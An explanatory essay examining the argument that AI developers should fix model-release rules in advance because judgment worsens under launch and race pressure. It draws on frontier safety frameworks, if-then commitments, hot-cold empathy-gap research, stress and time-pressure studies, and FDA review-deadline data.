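# Deciding AI Release Rules in Advance Because Judgment May Worsen Under Launch and Race Pressure

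## The case for deciding release rules in advance

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide whether to release each new model, to whom and with what protections. Some of them publish rules that settle part of this decision months or years ahead. One argument for such rules is that the people deciding will have worse judgment when a launch date is close or a rival is ahead, so they should set the rules while their judgment is still good. This is a form of precommitment, in which a person or an organization restricts its own later choices through a rule, a penalty or the removal of an option.

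Suppose a company has finished training a model, but a safety test of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon needs another ten days. A competitor launches a similar product next week. Testing has found nothing alarming so far. The company can release the model now, wait for the test, or release to only a few customers. Without a rule, its managers make this choice in launch week. If they adopted a rule last year that no model is released before that test is complete, they made the choice then, when they didn't know the competitor's launch date and knew little about the model.

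Releasing an AI model usually involves several decisions. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company whose models are among the most capable in existence, chooses which customers get access, which functions they get, and which safeguards to use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring for them. It also chooses whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Published weights can't be recalled, and anyone who has them can remove the refusals. Some decisions come before public release, because training and storing a dangerous model carry their own risks. Employees may use the model before the public does, and thieves may steal it from the company's servers.

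### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, protections and release. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, outlined the early design in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each policy to cover what observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, what protections the developer needs, which tests give early warning, how the developer will respond if protections lag behind, and how outsiders can check compliance. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions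 have begun to write some of the practices into law.

The early frameworks centre on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, the developer will either have stated protections in place or delay the work until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it at length in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

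Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment about advice on weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By his rough numbers, the person might have a college education, $50,000, six months and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. The "then" limits both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because a thief who has the weights can undo the training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store such a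 model, and in practice it would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared.

Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build the weapon with the model's help. Instead, developers can set laboratory tasks that involve a harmless organism and similar difficulties, or, as most did in 2024, give the model biology and chemistry questions that are much easier than the real task. A poor score on the easy questions is reassuring, but a good score shows little about whether the model could help with the real task. Because models also improve between tests, developers set the warning threshold below the level of real concern. Anthropic's policy at the time called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), with a buffer of about sixfold between the warning threshold and that level. In an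 interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2024, Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, said that if a model crossed the threshold, the company would either conclude that it still clearly lacked the dangerous capability, and might go to its board about a better test, or bring in the stricter protections.

The frameworks of that period differed in how much they settled beforehand. OpenAI's framework barred deployment of any model whose risk remained above "medium" on a four-step scale after safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework defined dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the matching protections case by case. This difference matters a great deal for the argument about pressure because, with a launch pending, Google DeepMind's managers would still have had to decide much of what an early rule is meant to settle.

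### What the proponents claimed

Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments have several benefits. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can accept the same commitment, since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond some testing. Test designers get a definite target. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in a given number of years can work backwards from that date and hire the security staff it will need. Developers can learn which safeguards and tests are practical by trying them, and regulators can later turn those into law. Companies might even compete on safeguards if they cannot sell powerful models without them.

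These benefits do not include protection against a developer's own later misjudgment. Karnofsky comes closest when he notes, in discussing accountability, that involving the board, staff and outside auditors means more people examine a decision, but his concern is that someone should notice non-compliance. He also says that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. METR gave three reasons for such policies: they appeal broadly, they help in ranking protective measures, and they provide practice for later regulation. None of these reasons is about how well executives make decisions during a launch, though METR did ask developers not to change their policies in a "rushed or opaque way".

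In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a different reason for deciding early. He argued that companies and governments give up possible future value much more willingly than value they already hold, so they accept strict conditions more easily while those conditions apply only to future models. This explains why an early rule may be stricter, but it does not show that the rule is wiser. It also gives reason to worry that the rule won't last, because by the time it restricts them, they will already hold the value they would have to give up.

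Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people fear AI companies will do the wrong thing "when it comes down to it". These people want the companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible, because a vague policy leaves room for motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion one would like to reach. He thinks this argument is fair but incomplete.

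### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Judgment predictably worsens under pressure.
2. The people affected will not correct for this at the time.
3. Following a rule written earlier would lead to better choices, even though its authors knew less.
4. The rule would hold.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, though early rules might still be worth having for the reasons Karnofsky and METR gave.

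Much of the case for deciding release rules in advance depends on pressure worsening judgment in a predictable direction. If pressure made some managers reckless and others timid, nobody could write a rule in advance to offset it. The best support would come from experiments that randomly assign people to decide with or without a deadline or a rival, give everyone the same information and payoffs, and find that the errors under pressure lean one way. The payoffs have to match because a rival's launch may increase the losses from delay, which would give even a calm person good reason to hurry. The premise would be weaker if people under pressure decided as well as others, or if the effect disappeared among experienced people working in a group.

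The second premise is that people who know they are in a hurry will not do enough to correct for it, even though they could slow down, consult a colleague with no stake in the launch, or ask for a wider margin of safety. Studies in which people underestimate how far pressure will sway them would support this premise, as would records of teams that were warned and carried on. If ordinary remedies work, such as a second opinion, a day's delay, or a board that asks awkward questions, the premise is false and there is much less need for a binding rule.

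The third premise is that pressure harms decisions made at release time more than missing information harms rules written in advance. Testing this requires weighing how serious the mistakes are as well as counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule needlessly delays three safe models in ten by a month each, and that managers without a rule release one dangerous model in ten. Which is worse depends on how much harm a month's delay does and how much a dangerous release does, and these are among the things people disagree about most in debates about AI. The most useful evidence would be past cases where it is possible to reconstruct what the rule required, what the people facing the decision chose, and what happened as a result.

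Anyone who sets a rule early does so without knowing facts that emerge later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie paper that the risks now under study may not be the most important ones, and that today's commitments may later look ill-conceived. Joseph pointed out that a very precise rule can do harm if it proves wrong, and that a company that has to change it loses some credibility. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in May 2025, when it turned on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky reports, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single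 line that a model would cross at a recognizable moment.

The remaining question is whether the rule would hold. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's board had formally adopted the policy and that staff would refuse to train a model in breach of it. He found it hard to imagine anyone getting the company to skip the policy for one model to make money. He may have been right, but he was calmly predicting how colleagues would behave under pressure, and anyone who accepts the rest of the argument has reason to be wary of such predictions. A commenter beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. METR itself had suggested an exception for developers who believe that rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk and who have exhausted other ways of preventing it. They would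 have to tell their staff, their board and the authorities that their own work is no longer safe. The exception is defensible, but a company would use it in the middle of a race, when, if the argument is right, its judgment is worst.

The fourth premise would have good support if companies had kept a rule even though it hurt them and they could have dropped it, or if outside bodies had the power to enforce one. Amendments made just as a rule starts to constrain a company would be evidence against the premise. The obvious case to examine is Anthropic's 2026 revision, which removed the commitment to pause that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

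### Wants, beliefs and process

"Worse judgment" under pressure can mean a change in what people want, what they believe, or how they gather and weigh information, and these changes have different remedies. An experiment in which people take bigger gambles near a deadline does not by itself show which change has happened.

Launch pressure may change what a decision-maker wants even when her beliefs stay the same. In January, the head of an AI company might gladly give up a week's lead to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping a terrorist. In launch week she might refuse, although she has the same information and estimates the same chance. Her later choice is not obviously a mistake, because the case for an advance rule still has to explain why her January preference should govern. Ulysses contracts, in which people ask others to hold them to a present decision against their own later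 wishes, raise the same difficulty. If her later preference is the problem, the rule has to remove the option of early release or attach a heavy penalty to it, because a reminder will do little for someone who no longer wants to wait.

Suppose instead that her aims stay the same, but her estimate of the chance that the unfinished test will find something drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, with no new result to account for it. A threshold fixed in advance, or an estimate from someone outside the company, might help. But a rule can also make this kind of error more likely. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability lines would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, which gave it a strong reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant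 capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

Finally, she may keep the same aims and first estimate but put less work into the decision. She may read the summary and skip the report, consult four people instead of ten, and treat a partial result as final. Tests of AI models are vulnerable to this because the results depend on how hard the testers try. Joseph warned that a model may seem to lack a dangerous capability when a little more effort would have revealed it. A hurried team can therefore complete every test on the list and still get a falsely reassuring answer. Rules about process, such as a minimum testing time or a requirement that skilled researchers take part, need less foresight to write than rules about outcomes, since nobody has to predict what the tests will find.

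## Why calm people mispredict their choices under pressure

A manager has little reason to write a strict release rule in January if she believes she will want the same things in launch week. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) explained why people often mispredict what they will want, and he and other researchers have since tested the idea on choices about snacks, sex and winter gear.

### Hot and cold states

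Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug cravings, and moods and emotions such as fear and anger. These factors feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and also change how much a person wants other things.

In Loewenstein's view, people handle mild visceral factors sensibly. Someone who is a little sleepy goes home early and loses little. A stronger feeling draws attention to whatever would relieve it, and other goods lose their value. The person also becomes impatient for relief and more selfish. When the feeling is strongest, people hardly decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. He expected the impatience to be limited to whatever brings relief, so a hungry person would be short-sighted about food but would choose between money today and money next week much as anyone else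 would.

A hot state is one in which emotion, bodily need or arousal strongly affects choice. People in a calm, or cold, state tend to underestimate how much a hot state will change their behavior. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap because it resembles the difficulty of empathizing with another person. People in a hot state also mispredict what they will want once they are calm, as when a hungry shopper buys food that he won't want after dinner. Loewenstein thought this reverse gap was probably minor, and he called all his propositions tentative.

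Loewenstein traced these mispredictions partly to memory. People can call up a face or a tune at will, but rarely a pain. In a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley, 59 percent of people remembered something of how a past pain had felt, but nobody could feel it again. Experience may therefore help less than expected. Loewenstein describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority wanted to do without it, but most of them changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before.

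Few people would want a hospital to hold those women to their first answer, which is a problem for arguments that use the empathy gap to justify binding rules. Loewenstein also noticed that calmness affects self-restraint in two opposite ways. A calm person gives little weight to her future discomfort, so she readily puts the alarm clock across the room. But she may also fail to foresee that she will want to stay in bed, and so leave the clock on the bedside table. People considering a release rule while calm could likewise make it too harsh, or not bother to write it.

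### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the idea into a formula. They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far, and they call this error projection bias. With "utility" standing for how good or bad an outcome is for a person, the simplest version is:

predicted utility in a future state = (1 − α) × true utility in that state + α × utility in the present state

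The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0 a person predicts correctly, and at 1 she thinks her tastes won't change at all. In the model, she knows which state is coming. She may know that launch week is coming and will be tense, and still misjudge how the tension will change her tastes.

Suppose a manager must decide whether to delay a release for a safety test. She always values the safety benefit at 8, but the burden of the delay feels like 4 when she is calm in January and 14 when she is under pressure in launch week. She therefore wants to wait when she considers the choice in January, but wants to release when launch week arrives. If her α is 0.5, she predicts in January that the burden will feel like 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9. That is more than 8, so she expects to be tempted to release and has a reason to commit to a rule in advance. If her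 α is 0.8, she predicts 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6, expects to wait without help, and sees no need for a rule. The predicted burden equals the benefit when α is 0.6, so she sees a reason for a rule only if her α is below that.

Even with an α of 0.5, she expects the cost to exceed the benefit by 1, but the actual difference will be 6, so any penalty she sets for herself may be too small. She misjudges how much she will want to release. Restraint bias is a separate error, in which people overestimate their ability to resist such a desire.

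In launch week the formula gives the opposite error. Suppose she tries to predict how much the delay will bother her a month later, when the true figure will be 4 again. With an α of 0.5, she predicts 9. She therefore overestimates how long the distress of waiting will last. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people don't notice this error, which fits the second premise of the argument for early rules, that people under pressure won't correct for it.

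Someone this unaware might not write a rule in the first place. In a footnote, Loewenstein and colleagues allow for a more sophisticated person, who knows she always buys too much when hungry but still does it every time. The case for early release rules depends on people somewhat like her, who understand the problem well enough in general to write a rule, but not well enough in launch week to do without it.

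Their analysis of durable goods gives another reason to worry about choices that people can postpone but can't undo. A shopper who thinks about a car every day for a month will buy it if he overvalues it on any one of those days, but he will miss a car he should buy only if he undervalues it every day. If launch pressure varies from day to day, a release has the same asymmetry. A company can hold a model back for weeks, give in on one day when the pressure is high, and then be unable to recall the published weights.

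The best reason to prefer the manager's January choice is that a dangerous release would harm people outside the company, whose stake doesn't change with her stress. The formula alone doesn't show that she ought to wait. In the model, 14 is the true burden of delay on her in launch week, as real as the 4 in January, so an adviser who cared only about her feelings that week would tell her to release.

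### Snacks, mugs, arousal and the weather

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how well hungry people predict what they will want when full, and the reverse. They offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital, a free snack to arrive a week later. The choice was between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars. Half the employees chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and half chose just after lunch. Within each half, some knew that the snack would come in the late afternoon and others that it would come after lunch. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack in advance.

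| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Being hungry when choosing a snack for next week raised the share of people choosing an unhealthy one by 22 percentage points among those who would be hungry at delivery and by 16 points among those who would be full. Today's hunger has no bearing on how the snack will taste next week. The two gaps were about equal, so the reverse gap was not the minor effect Loewenstein had supposed.

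People adjusted for their future state, but too little. Treating these percentages as utilities, which is a stretch, gives an α of roughly 0.4 for full people predicting hunger and 0.3 for hungry people predicting fullness. With an α of 0.4, the invented manager would predict a cost of 10 and want a rule, so an empathy gap of this size need not stop people from anticipating a problem.

A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. Of those who had picked fruit, 82 percent of the hungry people and more than 60 percent of the full ones now took an unhealthy snack. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen argue that people switched because they gave more weight to a pleasure once it was immediate, not because they had mispredicted what they would want. People who were hungry on both occasions already knew what hunger felt like when they first chose, and they still switched.

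Ulysses knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A company could also foresee in January exactly how much it will want to release a model in launch week, and still break its rule when that week comes.

Owning something produces an empathy gap even when no bodily need is involved. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, 14 people at Carnegie Mellon looked at a coffee mug, imagined owning it, and predicted they would sell it for $3.73 on average. Once they had the mug, they asked for $5.40. Another 22 people at the University of Pittsburgh predicted $3.27 and then asked for $4.56. The groups and sums were small, but the results bear on Evan Hubinger's claim that companies give up possible future value more willingly than value they already hold. People also seem not to foresee how attached they will become to what they own.

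*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on hot states, which tested sexual arousal. Ariely and Loewenstein recruited 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, to answer questions in private on laptops. The main comparison uses the 24 who answered both when calm and while masturbating to erotic pictures. They answered on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, the men averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of sex, they averaged 30 when calm and 51 when aroused.

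Their factual beliefs moved much less. Agreement that a woman can still get pregnant if the man withdraws was 92 whether or not they were aroused. Arousal appears to have changed what these men wanted more than what they believed about the risks. The lack of an overall effect across the eight questions about unsafe sex means little, because the riskier answer was a high number on some questions and a low number on others, so the shifts largely cancelled out.

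Ariely and Loewenstein observed no actual behaviour, so they couldn't establish which set of answers was the better prediction. The aroused men also had to move between three panels on the screen, which may have made them answer less carefully, and careless answers drift towards the middle of a scale. Imhoff and Schmidt checked for this in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, which reports two laboratory experiments with 84 and 86 men and women who listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal shifted both sexes' answers to sexual questions but not their answers about other behaviour that people normally restrain, which carelessness would also have shifted. A later replication, *Love on the Brain*, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, though less than in the 2006 study. The effect is probably real, but the numbers from 24 students are a poor guide to its size.

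Sales records avoid the trouble with hypothetical questions. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders of cold-weather items. They estimated a modest effect: a temperature 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. Returns are useful evidence here because people who had sensibly ordered warm things on a cold day would keep them.

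Larger purchases also vary with the weather. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that buyers are more likely to choose a convertible when it is warm or sunny and a four-wheel drive after a snowstorm. They also pay more for a house with a swimming pool when it is hot. These patterns alone don't prove that buyers are making a mistake, since sunshine may bring out people who were going to buy a convertible anyway.

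### From snacks to product launches

Most of this evidence concerns hunger, craving, sexual arousal and the weather. None of these researchers asked professionals to predict a decision at work and then watched them make it.

The evidence is weaker for the cases closest to professional pressure. Loewenstein cites a study of people who had learned the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give someone what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most people in the later study thought they would have refused. They may have underestimated the pressure, or they may just have thought they were better than average, and nobody tested whether they would in fact refuse.

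Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a survey in which assistant professors at the University of Texas expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for longer than it had affected earlier candidates. A manager who similarly overestimated how long losing a race would hurt would see more reason to release early than there was. But the survey compared some people's predictions with other people's experience, and it measured feelings rather than choices.

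The gap may extend to product launches. Fear, anger and fatigue all fit Loewenstein's definition of a visceral factor, and a launch can cause any of them. The mug experiment also suggests that people mispredict things other than their appetites. But on Loewenstein's account, a deadline would distort choice only through the feelings it causes, and only if they were strong, so a team that is mildly tense for three months might decide quite well.

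It is also unclear how much a hot state affects unrelated choices. Loewenstein's account of hunger and the experiments by Imhoff and Schmidt both suggest a narrow effect. Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused students were also more short-sighted and took more risks with money, but those choices were hypothetical, and the footnote gives no figures. If the effect is narrow, launch pressure might make people eager to finish or to beat a rival, but leave the rest of their judgment intact. That eagerness could be enough to damage a release decision, but nobody can infer that from a study of snack choices.

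A more direct test would be to ask a company's staff, months before a launch, which test results would make them delay it and whether they expect to change their minds. Researchers would repeat the questions in launch week, giving staff the same information about the model and the market. If the answers had shifted towards release and the staff hadn't expected it, they would have shown a cold-to-hot empathy gap in a real launch. If they had expected the shift, they would, like Ulysses, have foreseen the temptation, and could write a rule with a fair idea of the pressure it had to withstand.

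## What time pressure, stress and deadlines do to decisions

The empathy gap concerns what people want, but a tense launch may also affect how well they think. Decision-makers may have too little time to look at the evidence. They may be under acute stress, with a racing heart and raised stress hormones. Even if they are calm and have enough time, a fixed date, such as a space shuttle's slot in a launch schedule, may change where they put their effort and how much evidence they ask for.

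### Too little time

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded what people look at when time runs short. Participants chose between gambles, with each payoff and probability hidden until they moved the mouse to it, so the researchers knew what each person had read, in what order and for how long. With a limit of 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and skipped some of the less important figures. With 15 seconds, they also switched from weighing each gamble as a whole to comparing the gambles one feature at a time.

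Switching to a simpler method when time is short can be sensible. In the researchers' computer simulations, rules that used only the most important features did better under a tight time limit than a full calculation that ran out of time. Managers who check one decisive test result may likewise choose better than managers who start a long risk assessment and stop a quarter of the way through, although another week would usually improve their decision further.

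People who use less information under time pressure don't necessarily take more risk. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) gave people gambles with and without a tight time limit. When the gambles offered only gains, people avoided risk about as much with the limit as without it. When the gambles involved only losses, people tended to take the risk if they had plenty of time but became cautious if they were hurried. When both gains and losses were possible, time pressure could make people more averse to losing or more attracted to winning, depending on how the researchers described the gamble. A release decision also involves both possible gains and possible losses, so a hurried manager might lean one way if her colleagues talk about customers and the other way if they talk about accidents.

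### Acute stress

Experimenters usually create stress by having people give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 data sets with 1,829 participants who made decisions after a stressful task like these or a harmless equivalent. Stressed people took somewhat more risk and made somewhat worse decisions. The average difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If one picked a stressed and an unstressed person at random, the stressed one would take more risk about 55 percent of the time.

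The effect came from tasks in which taking risks was a poor strategy, where it was 0.26, compared with 0.01 in other tasks. Psychological stressors such as the speech had an effect of 0.19, while physical ones such as ice water had no clear effect. Starcke and Brand found that people's age and sex, the strength of their hormonal response and the delay between stress and decision did not reliably change the result.

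Longer stress may have the opposite effect. In *Cortisol Shifts Financial Risk Preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers either a placebo or hydrocortisone, a drug form of the stress hormone cortisol. Over eight days, the drug raised cortisol about as much as the researchers had earlier seen it rise in financial traders during volatile markets, and the volunteers who took it became more cautious with money. Taking a hormone isn't the same as worrying about a product, and cortisol is only part of the body's response to stress. But a launch team is more likely to face days of stress than a single stressful speech, so it would be rash to assume that stress will push it towards release.

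### Experts in a hurry

Most participants in these experiments were doing an unfamiliar task. People who make fast decisions for a living often decide well under time pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. In *Sources of Power* (1998), he calls their method recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognizes the fire as a familiar kind, thinks of a response that usually works, imagines carrying it out, and goes ahead unless he foresees a problem. This takes seconds, so time pressure does little harm. Klein relied on the commanders' memories, though, and people may remember a decision as smoother than it was.

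Chess gives a more objective measure because others can judge each move. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988), in *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess*, found that masters' moves lost little quality in very fast games, while weaker players' moves lost much more. But Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found more serious errors in rapid games than in slow ones.

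Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only when the environment has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions. Managers who release advanced AI models make only a few release decisions a year, about models that differ from earlier ones, and may learn about a mistake late or never. There is little reason to expect their judgment to hold up under time pressure as well as a chess master's does.

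### The FDA's review clock

Drug regulators are a closer comparison. They must decide on incomplete evidence whether to approve a product that may do harm, and researchers can compare their review times with the products' later safety records across hundreds of decisions.

An American company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limits on these reviews, and critics complained that it was slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for meeting target times. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant advance or treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy. It had twelve months for other drugs, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. If the agency finished fewer than 90% of reviews on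 time, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines had more safety problems once on sale. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA deputy director also pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

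The FDA then released its own data, counting a drug as a deadline approval only if it was approved in the first round of review and in the last two months of the standard period. Among the 226 drugs approved at other times, the FDA listed six safety withdrawals, or 2.7 percent, and 19 new boxed warnings (prominent safety notices on a drug's label), or 8.4 percent. With so few withdrawals, disagreements over dates and categories can change the rates substantially. Moving two of the six withdrawn drugs into the deadline group would cut the other group's withdrawal rate by about a third.

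Carpenter returned to the question with new co-authors and more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it was a twelfth of that peak. Before 1992 there was no sixth-month peak. For standard drugs, once the deadline moved to the tenth month, approval in that month became much more likely, though the fall afterwards was not statistically clear.

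They then looked at the safety record of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. A drug approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. It also had more safety alerts. The estimates are imprecise, since the standard errors give 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

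Ambiguous trial results, as well as hasty review, could explain why drugs approved close to the deadline more often prove dangerous. A drug with clean results may get through in seven months, while one with ambiguous results keeps reviewers busy until the deadline and would more often prove dangerous even if nobody hurried. To reduce this problem, Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, priority status, the number of drugs already treating the condition, the company's experience and the year. In a separate analysis, they compared deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. None of these measures captures how ambiguous the trial results were, and the researchers acknowledge that data of this kind can't rule out such explanations.

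The researchers suspected that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. A rushed review may therefore cause harm even when approval is the right decision, because the label may give an unsafe dose or omit a dangerous interaction. Similarly, an AI company could be right to release a model but rush its decisions about who may use it and for what.

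FDA staff did not accept the second study either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that it contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between drugs that could explain the result). Once they corrected for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the agency's 2008 letter to the journal, so they were defending the agency's record. Their interest is a reason to want an outside check, but it doesn't affect whether the errors they list exist.

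Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that priority drugs and drugs with a boxed warning from the start had more serious problems after approval. Other easily measured facts about a review generally didn't predict such problems. Some of the extra risk may be deliberate. The researchers noted that doctors can accept more danger from a drug for a more serious illness, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

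Other research on recent approvals supports both explanations. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reported that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer safety problems, perhaps because the evidence for them was clearer, which fits the idea that difficult drugs take longer. But it also reported that safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, after adjusting for several differences between the drugs. These events ranged from minor to serious.

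Comparisons of the years before and after 1992 do not settle whether deadlines made the FDA's drug reviews worse. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* reported a rise in both warnings and withdrawals but could not establish the cause. The 1992 law added reviewers as well as deadlines, so the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made a few worse.

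It is fairly certain that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's drug approvals, but less certain that they made the approvals less safe. Even if they did, they may not have done so by impairing reviewers' judgment. A calm official might cut a review short because missing the target could cost the agency money.

The FDA's review deadline was also a rule fixed in advance. Congress set it because it expected the agency to take too long, but the deadline may have created a new source of error. An AI company that commits early to a release date could create the same problem, whereas a commitment to finish a particular test leaves the date open.

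### Approvals before the holidays

A date can affect regulators even when no law penalizes missing it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect elsewhere.

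Formal targets cannot easily explain this pattern. They differ from country to country, and each application has its own due date. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a push to improve its annual figures would come then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break or a new year.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. This increase is statistically significant in the European data and just short of significance in the American data. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the American increase is significant and the European one is not. December drugs drew even more reports in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, as one would expect if reviewers hurry more when they have more work left.

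Doctors, patients and manufacturers file these reports, and a widely used drug will get many of them however safe it is. Cohen and colleagues therefore checked that the American results held after adjusting for how widely people used each drug.

They also tested whether December drugs differed from other drugs in ways that could explain the gap. Priority status didn't account for it. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and they hadn't spent unusually long under review, as they would have if regulators saved difficult cases for the end of the year.

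To test whether drug companies had timed their weaker applications to reach a tired reviewer in December, the researchers used application dates to work out which drugs were due for a decision that month. Under the American targets, these were drugs submitted in February for a standard review or in June for a priority one. They had no more adverse effects than the rest, and the higher rate appeared only among drugs that regulators actually approved in December.

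This makes haste a more convincing explanation here than in the studies of formal deadlines. A drug with ambiguous evidence would tend to use up its full ten-month review, which can end at any time of year, so there is no obvious reason for such drugs to cluster in December. Some doubt remains because reviewers choose which files to finish before the holiday. If they finish those whose makers complain most, the December drugs could differ in unmeasured ways.

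Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why haste would lead reviewers to approve drugs, even though a rejection would also finish the review. The press and politicians judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. Companies and patients protest at once when a drug is turned down, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Nobody can point to the injuries that a rejection prevented. The FDA also approves about 60 percent of applications, so approval may have become the default.

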